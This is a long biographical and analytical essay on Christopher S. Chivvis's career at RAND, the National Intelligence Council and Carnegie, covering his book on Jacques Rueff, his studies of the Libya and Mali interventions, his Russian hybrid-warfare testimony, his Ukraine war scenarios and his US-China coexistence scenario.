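# Christopher S. Chivvis: A Career from RAND and the National Intelligence Council to Carnegie

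## Education, first book and the institutions where Chivvis has worked

Christopher S. Chivvis is an American foreign-policy analyst who directs the American Statecraft Program, which studies US foreign policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Chivvis previously worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, and served as the US government's national intelligence officer for Europe. Chivvis has written books about the NATO intervention in Libya and the French war in Mali, and an earlier one about a French economist who wanted to bring back the gold standard. Since 2024 Chivvis has also written about artificial intelligence and its effects on war and US-China relations.

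In 2026 the staff biography on the Carnegie Endowment's website, *Christopher S. Chivvis*, still listed him as a senior fellow and director, and the programme was still publishing that November. The biography describes more than two decades of work on foreign policy and national security but gives no years, so a chronology has to come from older author notes and faculty profiles, several of which are also undated.

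### Education and career outline

Chivvis was in the class of 1989 at the Hotchkiss School, a boarding school in Connecticut, according to its student newspaper, The Hotchkiss Record. In 2003, Chivvis received a PhD in European Studies from Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). The biography published with *Three Challenges Still Await NATO*, Chivvis's 2012 commentary for GlobalSecurity.org, gives both the field and the year. None of the biographies lists a first degree or a master's, and they contain little else about the fourteen years between school and doctorate.

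Some of his early posts may fall in that gap. The GlobalSecurity.org biography lists, without dates, research positions at two foreign-policy institutes, Ifri in Paris and SWP in Berlin, and graduate teaching at SAIS, New York University and Sciences Po in Paris. A SAIS faculty profile, which survives in Coursalytics' copy, *Christopher Chivvis*, lists French, German and Spanish as his working languages.

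A RAND monograph on Pakistan places Chivvis at RAND by the end of 2009, but exactly when Chivvis joined is unclear. The bookseller's listing, Bookswagon's *Christopher S Chivvis*, dates the monograph to November 2009. The earliest trace is Chivvis's *Challenges Ahead for the EU's Security and Defense Policy* (2009), a January commentary that appears beside a RAND biography. But the biography mentions the monograph, so somebody must have updated it later, and the January date proves little about when Chivvis joined.

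According to the SAIS profile, Chivvis served in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's policy staff, in 2010–2011. RAND published reports by Chivvis before and after that period, so it was probably a break in the RAND career. Chivvis later became associate director of RAND's International Security and Defense Policy Center, presumably the post that is listed in Carnegie's biography as deputy head of the international security program. The last RAND report in the Bookswagon listing dates from August 2017.

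Chivvis went from RAND to the National Intelligence Council and then to Carnegie. None of the biographies gives a year for either move. Chivvis held the Carnegie post by February 2025, the date of USCC's *Christopher Chivvis Bio* (2025). That biography introduced Chivvis to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

### RAND, the National Intelligence Council and Carnegie

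These three employers do related work under quite different rules, and the rules affect how much of Chivvis's thinking anyone outside can read.

RAND is an independent nonprofit. Public bodies, above all the Defense Department and the armed services, commission and pay for much of its research. These clients therefore choose many of the questions, though RAND guards its independence over the findings. Its analysts write under their own names, and reviewers check their drafts before publication. RAND puts most of its unclassified reports online, but research that draws on classified material usually stays out of public view.

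The National Intelligence Council (NIC) is a taxpayer-funded government body that works under the Director of National Intelligence. It writes the intelligence community's joint, longer-range assessments for the president, senior officials and members of Congress. A national intelligence officer is the council's senior analyst for one region or subject. Warsaw Security Forum's *William Berkley*, a profile of a deputy national intelligence officer for Europe, describes the job as leading, drafting and coordinating the community's strategic analyses of the region. A joint assessment has to express what many agencies can agree on, or where they dissent, so it is never one analyst's opinion. Most of these assessments are secret. Serving officers cannot publish their policy views freely, and former officers must submit writing that touches on their intelligence work for official review before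 it is published.

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Endowment in 1910. Its money comes from endowment income and from foundations, governments, companies and individual donors. It called itself "a unique global network of policy research centers" in a job advertisement, *Research Scholar, American Statecraft Program* (2025). Its scholars sign their work, speak for themselves and can tell a sitting government what to do. On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, Chivvis's programme published a commentary on how Congress might check the president, White's *Three Ways the New Democratic Congress Could Constrain Trump on Foreign Policy* (2026), which a serving intelligence officer could not have signed. But a think tank has to find donors for the subjects it wants to study, which limits this freedom.

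People move between think tanks and government. Chivvis told students at Hotchkiss that some of the most important foreign-policy officials in the Biden administration had come from Carnegie, and called such moves "one of the main ways that ideas flow from think tanks into government". In the other direction, Hartley (2026), who chairs Carnegie's board, announced in June 2026 that Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, would take up a leading role there on 28 September.

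Readers can find a great deal of Chivvis's work from RAND and Carnegie but almost nothing from the years in intelligence, when Chivvis was presumably writing just as much.

### *The Monetary Conservative*

Chivvis came to security policy from the history of economic ideas. Three years after the doctorate, the *Journal of Contemporary History* published Chivvis's twenty-page article *Charles de Gaulle, Jacques Rueff and French International monetary policy* (2006), on how France dealt with the dollar in the 1960s. *The Monetary Conservative* (2010), Chivvis's study of the economist Rueff's thought, followed in April 2010. The Rueff family opened his personal papers to Chivvis for the book. By the time it was published, RAND had issued the Pakistan monograph and a report on NATO's strategic concept, so the two lines of work overlapped.

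Jacques Rueff (1896–1978) was a French civil servant and economist who held that no free society can survive bad money. Samuel Gregg recounts his life in *Jacques Rueff's quest for monetary order*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. Rueff fought at the Somme and Verdun, trained at the École Polytechnique, the engineering school that supplied much of the French state's elite, and rose through the Finance Ministry. The German hyperinflation of the early 1920s horrified him. In the 1930s he defended the value of the franc so stubbornly that the finance minister, Vincent Auriol, threatened to send him to Morocco. The Vichy regime's antisemitic laws then pushed him into obscurity, where he wrote most of his main work, the roughly 200,000-word *L'Ordre social* (1945). In 1958 he designed the market reforms that Charles de Gaulle's government used to steady the French economy.

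Rueff called inflation "the work of the devil" and opposed it on political as much as economic grounds. In his account, a government promises benefits it dares not tax people to pay for, runs a deficit, and presses the central bank to cover it with new money. Prices rise, and everyone who holds savings or property finds that their legal claims buy less. Rueff called the unfunded promises "false rights", because the state honours them by reducing the value of real ones. Citizens learn to seek gains through politics instead of production. The state may then freeze prices and ration goods to hide the damage, and people who have lost faith in law and property start listening to anyone who offers order. Rueff's example was Nazi Germany, though he granted that more than economic policy lay behind the dictatorship. He did not object to public spending as such, and told readers of *L'Ordre social*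 that they could be liberals or socialists as long as they were not liars.

This put Rueff at odds with John Maynard Keynes, the British economist whose theory justified government spending in a slump. The two had argued in print as early as 1929, over German reparations. Chivvis traces their deeper disagreement to why prices, and especially wages, had stopped falling when demand fell. Keynes thought this was unavoidable after the First World War and the arrival of mass democracy, and that policy had to work around it. Rueff thought governments had caused it with measures such as unemployment benefits that kept wages above the level at which employers would hire.

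Rueff also denied that hoarding cash could cause lasting unemployment. He reasoned that under a gold standard, people who want more cash are in effect demanding more gold. Gold mining becomes more profitable, so mines hire the workers laid off by other industries. As Chivvis points out, Rueff had more trouble explaining how this would work with paper money, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant for the twentieth century.

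Rueff's most famous argument was that the Bretton Woods system, which the Allies agreed in 1944, allowed American deficits to persist. Under this system, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, while other currencies were tied only to the dollar. Under a classical gold standard, if Americans bought more from France than they sold there, the surplus dollars would return to Washington in exchange for gold. Credit in the United States would tighten, Americans would spend less abroad, and the deficit would close. Under Bretton Woods, the French central bank could keep the dollars as reserves and invest them in American securities, which pay interest, unlike gold. Because the money returned to the United States, American credit never tightened and the deficit continued. The dollars held abroad increased, but the gold backing them did not. Rueff remembered the pound's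 collapse in 1931 and expected the dollar to collapse too. He wanted countries to stop using dollars as reserves and return to gold.

The first half of this held up well. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and the system collapsed soon afterwards. The remedy won little support, even in Paris, where President de Gaulle listened to Rueff. De Gaulle publicly demanded a return to gold in the mid-1960s and had France exchange its dollars for bullion, but historians disagree about how much Rueff influenced him. Gregg thinks that de Gaulle "needed little pushing". Avaro (2024), in *Rueff Versus de Lattre*, describes a rival adviser, André de Lattre, who urged the president to help the Americans keep the system stable. According to *France and the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (1994), the gold purchases and the talk of a gold standard were bargaining threats,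 meant to push Washington into a more balanced version of the existing system. If that is right, de Gaulle used Rueff's language for an aim that Rueff did not share.

Chivvis argues that Rueff was a more interesting thinker than the gold campaign suggests. English-speaking readers knew Rueff mainly as a campaigner and knew little of his philosophy, since important parts of his work had never appeared in English. In Chivvis's account, Rueff believed in markets but thought they existed thanks to the state, a view Chivvis links to his French background. The book also makes bolder claims. Chivvis asks why France could not have combined social spending with stable money after the war, as West Germany did. Chivvis also connects Rueff to the financial crisis of 2008, arguing that China and other exporters sent their dollar earnings back to the United States, which helped keep interest rates low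 and inflate American markets until they crashed.

Ivo Maes, an economist at the National Bank of Belgium, gives the fullest scholarly assessment. In *Christopher S. Chivvis, The Monetary Conservative*, Maes (2011) praises the writing and how the book sets Rueff's ideas in their philosophical and historical context. He agrees that the dollar's special role was one of the most important defects in the world economy, and wanted the book to say more about it. But he finds Chivvis "rather too supportive of Rueff" and weaker on the economics. Chivvis concedes in passing that the supply of gold would probably not have kept up with the needs of the world economy, which Maes calls "not exactly a minor point". The German comparison is similarly flawed, because West Germany kept its money stable through an independent central bank and had no wish to return to gold.

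Maes criticises Chivvis most strongly on the Great Depression. Most economic historians now hold the gold standard largely responsible for it. Chivvis calls that argument weak "from the French perspective", arguing that France suffered when other countries abandoned gold. In reply, Maes cites the economist Douglas Irwin, who found that France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7% in 1926 to 27% in 1932, and estimated that French policy accounted for about half of the 30% fall in prices in 1930 and 1931. The timing supports Maes. Britain left gold only in September 1931, after much of that fall had already happened, so the abandonment of gold cannot explain it. Chivvis faithfully describes how the Finance Ministry in Paris saw the crisis, but that does not show what caused it.

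Flanders (2012), in *Christopher S. Chivvis, The Monetary Conservative*, reviewed the book for historians of economics, and Quennouëlle-Corre (2012), in *The Monetary Conservative*, reviewed it for business historians. Free-market writers also liked it. *The Disaster of Bretton Woods vs. a Real Gold Standard*, in Mises Wire, called it "outstanding" but wanted a fuller explanation of Rueff's case against Keynes. Maes, from the opposite camp, made a similar complaint. John Tamny, in RealClearMarkets' *The Monetary Conservative by C.S. Chivvis* (2010), warmly recommended the book but objected that Chivvis conceded too much by accepting that France made itself less competitive when it clung to gold in the 1930s. That concession suggests Chivvis was not simply Rueff's advocate, even if Maes has the better argument about the Depression.

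## The RAND years: Libya, counterterrorism and Russia

By the time *The Monetary Conservative* came out, Chivvis was mostly working on wars and their aftermath. The biography published with his 2009 commentary on European defence describes him as a specialist in transatlantic relations, European security and nation-building, which means restoring government and security after a conflict. It lists *Europe's Role in Nation Building*, a RAND monograph he wrote with James Dobbins and others. Dobbins, a former American ambassador, directed RAND's International Security and Defense Policy Center.

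Chivvis worked at the Pentagon in 2010–2011 on Eurasian security and NATO's relations with Russia, according to a witness biography printed by the House Armed Services Committee (2017). Little else about that job is public. Chivvis was back at RAND as a senior political scientist when the Libya book appeared. By December 2015, when RAND announced the Mali book in *New Book Outlines How French Strategies Prevented Al Qa'ida's Expansion in Mali* (2015), Chivvis was also associate director of the centre. Chivvis still held both titles in March 2017.

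### The decision to intervene in Libya

Chivvis was at the Pentagon in March 2011, when the United States and its allies began bombing Libya, and doubted that another war was wise while Iraq and Afghanistan were still costing so much. In the preface to *Toppling Qaddafi* (2014), Chivvis explains that research and talks with people who had run the war changed that view. RAND paid for part of the work from a fund for research its own staff propose. Some of the fund's money comes from Pentagon contracts, but no client set the question.

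The revolt began in February 2011, days after protesters forced out Egypt's president. Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya for 41 years, sent troops and aircraft against it and threatened on television to "cleanse Libya house-to-house". Chivvis reconstructs the Western response in the book and, more briefly, in a chapter of *Precision and Purpose* (2015), a RAND study of the air war that Karl Mueller edited. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, pressed for force first, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, soon joined him. Both had political as well as humanitarian reasons. Sarkozy had fumbled his response to the uprising in Tunisia, and Cameron's critics were attacking his defence cuts.

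Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, resisted a no-fly zone. It would have to start with strikes on Libya's air defences, which could look like another American attack on a Muslim country, and nobody had planned for what would come after Qaddafi. Other officials pointed out that it would do little good, since Qaddafi was attacking mainly with ground forces. On 10–11 March NATO's defence ministers agreed to act only if there was a demonstrable need, a sound legal basis and strong support in the region.

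That standard was met within a week, though it had looked demanding. On 12 March the Arab League endorsed a no-fly zone, and by 14 March Qaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city. The next day President Obama's advisers told him that a massacre was quite possible, but the only option they offered was a no-fly zone, which they agreed would not prevent one. He insisted on better options. Susan Rice, his ambassador to the United Nations, had already drafted a tougher resolution allowing "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, which is diplomatic language for war. The Security Council adopted it on 17 March with ten votes in favour; Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. At Lebanon's insistence, the text ruled out an occupying force.

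In Chivvis's account, the United States went to war because Benghazi was in imminent danger and officials had found a military option that might save it. He finds little evidence for the view, held by many journalists, that Sarkozy and Cameron changed Obama's mind. He treats the Arab League's vote as necessary but not decisive.

### Seven months of bombing

French aircraft struck first, on 19 March, and within hours the United States had fired more than a hundred cruise missiles at Libya's air defences. The coalition stopped the advance on Benghazi within a week. Obama had said from the start that the American role would then shrink. France wanted to direct the war through a coalition outside NATO, partly to limit Turkey's influence, but eventually agreed to NATO command. NATO took over on 31 March under a Canadian general, Charles Bouchard. All 28 allies formally approved decisions, but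 the eight that took part in the strike mission settled most of them beforehand. This spared the commanders the political disputes over target lists that had hampered NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999.

But the campaign soon stalled. The rebels lacked equipment and experience. NATO was short of tanker aircraft, surveillance and especially people trained to select targets, so the United States and other allies had to rush hundreds of staff to the air headquarters in Italy. Qaddafi's soldiers learned to disguise themselves as rebels or civilians.

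The aims were muddled too. The UN mandate covered only the protection of civilians. Obama had called for Qaddafi to go, then said on 28 March that regime change was not an objective of the operation. The countries carrying out the strikes eventually decided they could hit Qaddafi's forces anywhere in Libya as long as civilians were under attack somewhere. Chivvis blames the vagueness on the speed of events and the breadth of the coalition, since the Security Council would never have voted for Qaddafi's removal. Russia and China complained that NATO had stretched the mandate into one for regime change. Chivvis concedes this was ultimately true, but thinks Russia must have seen the possibility when it chose not to use its veto.

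Chivvis sees the relief of Misrata, the last rebel city in western Libya, as a turning point. NATO concentrated its strikes there from mid-April, and by the second week of May the rebels were pushing the besiegers out of the centre. If the city had fallen, rebels in the east might have sued for peace and left the country divided. France and Britain then added attack helicopters and sent trainers and supplies, while American officials argued for patience. France reportedly dropped weapons to rebels in the mountains west of Tripoli, who opened a new front and fought their way into the capital in August. Qaddafi's capture and death in October ended the war.

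Chivvis puts the size of the operation at more than 8,000 personnel, 21 warships and some 250 aircraft from 19 countries. The aircraft flew more than 26,000 sorties, or individual flights, and hit about 6,000 targets. It cost the coalition several billion dollars, and no coalition personnel died in operations over Libya, according to DefenceTalk's summary of *Precision and Purpose*. The RAND volume also compares it with earlier air wars:

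| Air campaign | Sorties | US share of sorties | Precision-guided share of bombs and missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 118,700 | 85% | 6% (US weapons only) |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 3,500 | 66% | 69% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 38,000 | about 39% | 29% (US weapons only) |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 23,900 | 86% | 57% |
| Libya, 2011 | 26,300 | 27% | 100% |

NATO flew roughly a quarter as many sorties per week in the Libyan campaign, which lasted seven months, as in the eleven-week Kosovo campaign. Chivvis calls this approach a "light footprint", meaning modest aims, limited airpower, no Western army on the ground and allies doing much of the fighting.

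### Success and its limits

Chivvis judged that the approach had worked. In *Libya*, a favourable review for the website War on the Rocks, Mulcaire (2014) explains that by Chivvis's standard the intervention succeeded because it met the objectives NATO had set at the outset. The initial objective was to stop violence against civilians. That standard is a reasonable way to judge a military operation, but it leaves out most of what happened to Libyans afterwards.

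The book's subtitle is *Libya and the Limits of Liberal Intervention*. Chivvis uses "liberal intervention" to mean the use of force to protect human rights, the rule of law and constitutional government. Some of the limits arise because Libya was an unusually favourable case. In Mulcaire's summary, Qaddafi was weak and had few friends abroad, the opposition was at least nominally united, and open desert suited an air campaign. Syria, which was in civil war when the book came out, offered none of these advantages. Other limits came from the allies, because European forces had struggled even against a weak opponent.

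Chivvis wrote that it would be "naïve" to think the United States could stop intervening, because the consequences of letting chaos spread were too serious. Washington therefore needed a cheaper way to intervene, Chivvis argued. Chivvis later urged greater restraint at Carnegie.

In his foreword, Dobbins warned of a different problem. The US had kept some military presence after nearly every intervention since 1945, but Libya had no peacekeepers, trainers or advisers, and he thought this might become the war's most controversial legacy.

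### Why the transition failed

Problems with Libya's transition were visible early. According to a short RAND paper published a year after Qaddafi's death, the light-footprint approach to the transition was facing its most serious test. In late 2013, shortly before *Toppling Qaddafi* came out, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat asked Chivvis to explain the kidnapping of Libya's prime minister.

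Chivvis and Martini (2014) gave the fullest explanation in *Libya After Qaddafi*. They drew on interviews in Tripoli and four Western capitals, and traced most of the failure to the fact that nobody managed to disarm and disband the rebel militias after the war. The resulting insecurity made it hard to build ministries or write a constitution. It also drove out some of the few foreigners who had come to help, and let criminals and jihadists spread.

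Libya's oil revenue could fund the militias' salaries indefinitely as well as reconstruction, so it was not the great advantage it should have been. In the summer of 2013, armed groups seized key oil facilities. The government raised salaries and subsidies, which distorted the economy further.

Chivvis and Martini argued that the intervening powers should have done more. The allies had ended their operations abruptly and left a small UN mission to coordinate support, while Libya's new leaders had to do almost everything else. Chivvis and Martini recommended a national reconciliation process and help with the army, the borders and public administration. They also wanted outside governments to be ready to intervene again.

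Together, the book and the report amount to a defence of the decision to intervene and a strong criticism of how the aftermath was handled. But the war is hard to separate from its aftermath. Western leaders agreed to fight partly because they would not have to occupy Libya, and the militias that would not disarm were the ground forces with which NATO had won. In the *Precision and Purpose* chapter, Chivvis describes several of these militias entering Tripoli in August 2011 and taking key sites that they held long after the war. An opponent of the war could fairly say that the allies never answered Gates's question about who would make sure that Qaddafi's successors were better.

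### The case against the Libyan war

Opponents also dispute that there was a massacre to prevent. MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012) points out that the death toll stood at 233 when a defecting Libyan diplomat warned of "genocide" in February 2011. Estimates of the final toll run as high as 30,000, and most of those people died after the Security Council authorised force. Richard Haass, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Senate during the war that he thought the administration had exaggerated the danger. He wanted a ceasefire that left Qaddafi in office. An International Security policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that radical Islamists who had fought Qaddafi later refused to disarm, and that insecurity spread to neighbouring Mali.

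Chivvis reports Haass's view in the book and comes closest to answering it in the later chapter, where he writes that Qaddafi's public rants "gave good reason to fear" an indiscriminate slaughter in Benghazi. Others have developed the defence further. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* notes that more than 1,000 people had died by 19 March, and compares Libya with the longer civil war that might have followed if NATO had stayed out. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, disputes the main criticisms one by one.

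The death tolls do not show whether the intervention saved lives. A low count in February is weak evidence of what an army would have done in Benghazi in March, and deaths during the war do not show how many people would have died without NATO. But the defenders' account of what would have happened otherwise is equally unprovable. Mulcaire relied on it in April 2014, when he dismissed talk of chaos because there was no open civil war in the streets. Civil war broke out again within months, split the country between rival governments and continued on and off until a ceasefire in 2020. The claim that NATO stopped an attack on Benghazi still holds, but it is much harder to argue that the light footprint worked if one considers what happened after October 2011.

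Some reviewers thought Chivvis was too close to the subject. Ahmed (2015), in *Ethics of Liberal Intervention*, calls Chivvis "the quintessential policy wonk" and thinks that someone who moves in and out of government was bound to write a favourable account. Ahmed quotes the book's conclusion that "ultimately the choice to intervene was the right one". Martinez's *Book review* in the left-wing Morning Star calls the book a mainstream attempt at a "retrospective justification for the war".

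Chivvis does not seem to have replied to either reviewer. The sources do tilt the story, though working in government does not make an argument wrong and Chivvis had started out as a sceptic. The chapter's notes cite many interviews with unnamed American and NATO officials, who had good reason to think well of their own war. The preface thanks some Libyans, but in the RAND volume another author, Frederic Wehrey, told the war from the rebels' side.

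### France in Mali

Chivvis's next book grew out of the same events. *Toppling Qaddafi* had suggested that France's action in Mali in 2013 showed the American approach to Libya might be repeatable. But the Libyan war had also helped cause the crisis in Mali. Tuareg fighters who had served Qaddafi went home with their weapons and joined a northern rebellion in 2012 that jihadist groups soon took over.

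Chivvis's *The French War on Al Qa'ida in Africa* opens in January 2013 with the Malian army fleeing an advancing column of jihadists. A few French troops with two helicopters stood between the column and Bamako, a capital of more than a million people with daily flights to Paris. France launched Operation Serval, in which special forces, warplanes and army units repelled the advance and then drove the jihadists from their refuge in the northern desert.

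RAND's summary of the book calls the operation "quick, effective, and relatively low cost". A separate study, which DefenceTalk summarised in *France's War in Mali*, helps to explain why. The French were good at quickly fielding small but very capable forces and regrouping them as the situation changed, because they had learned to split and recombine units smaller than a battalion. It also helped that the intervention had, as Utley observes in *Vive la Coloniale*, broad support in France, in Mali and abroad. Chivvis thought American planners could learn from this, after a decade in which the United States had fought terrorism with very large armies.

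The book relies on interviews with senior figures, including a former president of Mali and the French commander, according to a blurb on its publisher's page. Dobbins also praised it there, but he was not a neutral judge, having once headed Chivvis's centre. *Getting a read on Serval* (2016), a review on the Mali blog Bridges from Bamako, compared it with two French books, one by a Serval commander. The reviewer found Chivvis's assessment the broadest and most positive of the three, and noted that none of the authors was a Mali specialist. Specialist knowledge matters here because Serval's unsolved problems were mostly Malian. The army that had fled was still weak, the state had little authority in the north, and the jihadists who escaped could regroup.

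After saving Bamako in 2013, France replaced Serval in 2014 with Barkhane, a larger counterterrorism mission across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The violence spread anyway. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020, relations with Paris collapsed, and in 2022 France moved its forces to Niger. Bridges from Bamako's *How France lost Mali… and the Sahel* (2023) reports the journalist Rémi Carayol's view that France could never win this war and had learned nothing from its mistakes. Later in 2023 another junta forced French troops out of Niger. By late 2025 jihadists were cutting off fuel supplies to Bamako.

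Even so, Serval was not a military failure. It stopped an offensive, which a small, fast force can do. Holding territory afterwards takes a government that people will accept, which France could not supply. In *Was the Air War in Libya a Victory?*, Mueller (2015) warned against "excessive optimism about what military victory alone will accomplish", and the warning applies equally to Mali.

### Russian "hybrid warfare"

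Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 led Chivvis to return to the subject of the earlier Pentagon job. In 2015 Chivvis co-wrote a RAND paper on Russian foreign policy with Olga Oliker and others. On 22 March 2017 Chivvis testified to the House Armed Services Committee about "hybrid warfare", defining it as Moscow's use of a broad range of subversive instruments, many of them nonmilitary, to further Russian interests.

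The written testimony describes three uses for such methods. Russia could take territory without open battle, as in Crimea, where special forces without insignia, local allies and a propaganda campaign helped make a bloodless takeover possible. It could create a pretext for invasion, such as by stirring up the Russian minority in Estonia and then claiming to protect it. Or it could influence other countries' politics, which Chivvis considered the most pressing problem. The tools included hacking, television channels, paid internet trolls, gas pipelines, bribery and a nationalist motorcycle club. Chivvis saw some continuity with Soviet practice but thought the internet and closer economic ties had made Western societies easier to penetrate.

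Chivvis recommended that the White House coordinate the response, since no single department could handle it. He also recommended that the United States help European countries fight corruption, strengthen their security services and discredit Russian outlets instead of rebutting every false story. In written answers after the hearing, he added that new military spending should not come at the expense of the State Department and other civilian programmes.

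At the hearing, which the committee published as *The Evolution of Hybrid Warfare and Key Challenges* (2017), Representative Jim Cooper asked the witnesses to consider how America's adversaries saw American conduct. Chivvis agreed that Russia regarded American support for democracy and civil society abroad as hybrid warfare, but said this "doesn't change the reality" that Russia was undermining American interests in Europe. His reply is sound but incomplete, because it did not address the possibility that Moscow, if it believed it was defending itself, might see American countermeasures as further attacks.

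The evidence in the testimony is uneven. Crimea is a solid case, but Chivvis also wrote, without giving a source, that many experts saw Russian involvement in Britain's vote to leave the European Union. An article in War on the Rocks argues that few specialists on the Russian military believe in hybrid warfare as its proponents describe it, because the term has come to cover everything Russia does. Chivvis's list is open to this objection because it includes ordinary diplomacy, such as inviting favoured politicians to Moscow. He did tell the committee not to exaggerate the threat and noted that Russia's resources were limited.

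The term "hybrid warfare" has been criticized but is still in use. The Congressional Research Service report *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe* quotes NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, who told Congress in March 2026 that the United States was seeing "a fairly robust amount" of such activity, including sabotage. Chivvis had said in 2017 that the problem was "not going away" and had asked Congress to fund more intelligence collection and analysis on Europe. In his next job, at the National Intelligence Council, he led that analysis.

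## From national intelligence officer for Europe to Carnegie

Chivvis probably served as national intelligence officer for Europe at some point between Phyllis Berry's two periods in the role. According to the Atlantic Council's *Phyllis Berry*, she was acting officer until April 2018 and held the post in her own right from June 2021. By 3 March 2022, Chivvis was writing for Carnegie.

### The work of a national intelligence officer

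A joint assessment often starts with a question from the White House, a department or Congress. The national intelligence officer agrees on the assessment's scope with the agencies, then writes a draft or assigns it to an analyst. Representatives of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and others review the draft together, sometimes line by line. They argue over whether the evidence supports each judgement and how much confidence to express. The officer chairs these discussions, and any remaining dissent goes into the text. The heads of the agencies must also approve the most formal papers, called National Intelligence Estimates.

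The officer also briefs senior officials. Peter Schroeder, the principal deputy in the council's separate office for Russia and Eurasia from 2018 to 2022, advised the president, the Director of National Intelligence and congressional leaders, according to his Center for a New American Security profile. By convention, intelligence officers tell such people what is happening and what may follow, and leave policy choices to them.

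Chivvis has said little in public about his time in the post, and his Carnegie Endowment biography gives only the title. But he cited the experience in one sentence when he wrote about the war in Ukraine.

### How the war in Ukraine might end

A week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chivvis's *How Does This End?* (2022) narrowed the possibilities to two. The war could escalate, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons, or Russia could defeat Ukraine and impose "a bitter peace". He based this on "scores of war games" held for the American and allied governments and on his experience as national intelligence officer.

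Most of the detail comes from war games, in which players act for rival governments and respond to each other's moves. Chivvis had run some after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. They suggested that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, it would probably start with a sudden test, or an explosion high above a Ukrainian or NATO city that knocked out its electricity, rather than a strike on a military target in Ukraine. The best American reply was to hit a target of similar value, then hold back and negotiate. In most games Russia struck again anyway. The two sides stopped there only if both had a political way out and Washington and Moscow could still talk. In all the other games, Chivvis wrote, "the world is basically destroyed". He did not attribute any specific finding to his intelligence job.

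Chivvis concluded that Washington should resist calls to escalate and should prepare for an ugly settlement. He thought even a Russian puppet government in Kyiv would be better than a nuclear war.

Chivvis wrongly expected Russia to force out Ukraine's government, if necessary by levelling a city such as Kharkiv. Within weeks Russian troops had retreated from around Kyiv, and that autumn Ukraine recaptured large areas in the east and south. The war was still going on in January 2026, when Wulf (2026) set out four scenarios in *Contested Future Paths in the War Against Ukraine*, including "war without end", which Chivvis had left out. Chivvis's nuclear warning is harder to judge. War games can show how escalation might unfold, but players risk nothing by using imaginary weapons, so the games are poor evidence of how likely a real leader is to use nuclear weapons.

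### The American Statecraft Program

Chivvis's advice on Ukraine fits the aim of the programme he directs, which Carnegie Endowment's *American Statecraft* describes as a "more disciplined U.S. foreign policy" that reflects American values and is "cognizant of the limits of American power". He leads the programme's research and has co-written its main reports. It is difficult to tell how far the outlook is his own, since colleagues such as the historian Stephen Wertheim also argue for a more modest American role. The programme also produces a podcast hosted by the former diplomat Aaron David Miller and the Pivotal States series, which covers US policy towards strategically important countries and includes an episode on AI.

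In *Strategic Change in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Chivvis, Jennifer Kavanagh, Sahil Lauji and others examined how large shifts in policy happen despite pressure to maintain the status quo, a practical question for a programme that wants such a shift. In *Legacy or Liability?*, Chivvis, Kristin Zhu, Beatrix Geaghan-Breiner and others assessed how useful US alliances are in competing with China. They found that alliances remain crucial, but that Washington needs to be realistic about their drawbacks as well as their benefits. This approach treats alliances as a means to an end, which will worry allies who thought the commitment was permanent.

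Chivvis also looked at public support for a smaller U.S. role in the world. He and Lauren Morganbesser found that Generation Z Americans are broadly internationalist, but that most want their country to do less abroad, including in Ukraine.

Chivvis applied this thinking to Europe in a Foreign Affairs article, "How U.S. Forces Should Leave Europe". He argued that Europeans should take over more of their own defence now, before their political will fades or an emergency elsewhere forces the Americans to leave suddenly. In The Bulwark's *Withdrawing from Europe Would Be a Strategic Blunder*, a critic called him "rightfully respected" but rejected the plan. Some of the best evidence for the critic's view comes from Chivvis's own history of the Libyan war, where European forces struggled against a much weaker enemy than Russia. Their difficulties are a good reason to withdraw slowly, but they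 do not show that Europe could never defend itself alone.

### A scenario for coexistence with China

*U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), the programme's most ambitious work on China, came out on 17 October 2024, less than three weeks before the US presidential election. It was an attempt to describe a realistic future that was better than the present. Chivvis edited the eleven chapters and wrote the first. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, wrote the preface.

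In his chapter, which is not a forecast, Chivvis argued that governments that expect war take precautions that can help cause it, and that policymakers cannot work towards a calmer relationship without some idea of what it would look like. In a video released with the volume, *How can the U.S. and China Reach a Realistic Coexistence?* (2024), he discussed how the two countries could become less hostile without the United States giving up its vital interests.

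In the scenario's central bargain, the United States would accept China's continued growth and a larger Chinese role in the world, while working to prevent China from dominating East Asia. China would settle for something close to equality in the region and show that it did not want to replace American global dominance with its own. It would keep its claim to Taiwan and not renounce force, but it would not step up its efforts to change the island's status by force. Both countries would compete for wealth without deliberately damaging each other. Crisis procedures, arms control and cooperation on a few global problems would serve as "scaffolding".

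Chivvis's model is détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. He attributes it to three conditions: some domestic support in both countries, a shared recognition that neither could gain much more by military means, and a common interest in reducing the cost and danger of the arms race. He admits one large difference, which is that Washington and Moscow broadly agreed by the late 1960s on what the status quo in Europe was, while Washington and Beijing disagree about what it is in East Asia. Americans think China is threatening to change Taiwan's status by force, and China thinks the United States is encouraging the island towards permanent separation.

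The economic part of the scenario depends on China not pulling far ahead. Chivvis cites forecasts that Chinese growth will slow from 5% in 2024 to a little over 3% in 2029. At those rates, China's economy might overtake America's by 2050, but would be only about 15% larger. Chivvis thinks rough parity would calm American fears and discourage Chinese hopes of global dominance. He would like trade to remain substantial, since a China that needs Western markets has more to lose from attacking Taiwan. But he does not consider substantial trade essential, because the Americans and Soviets achieved détente with far less.

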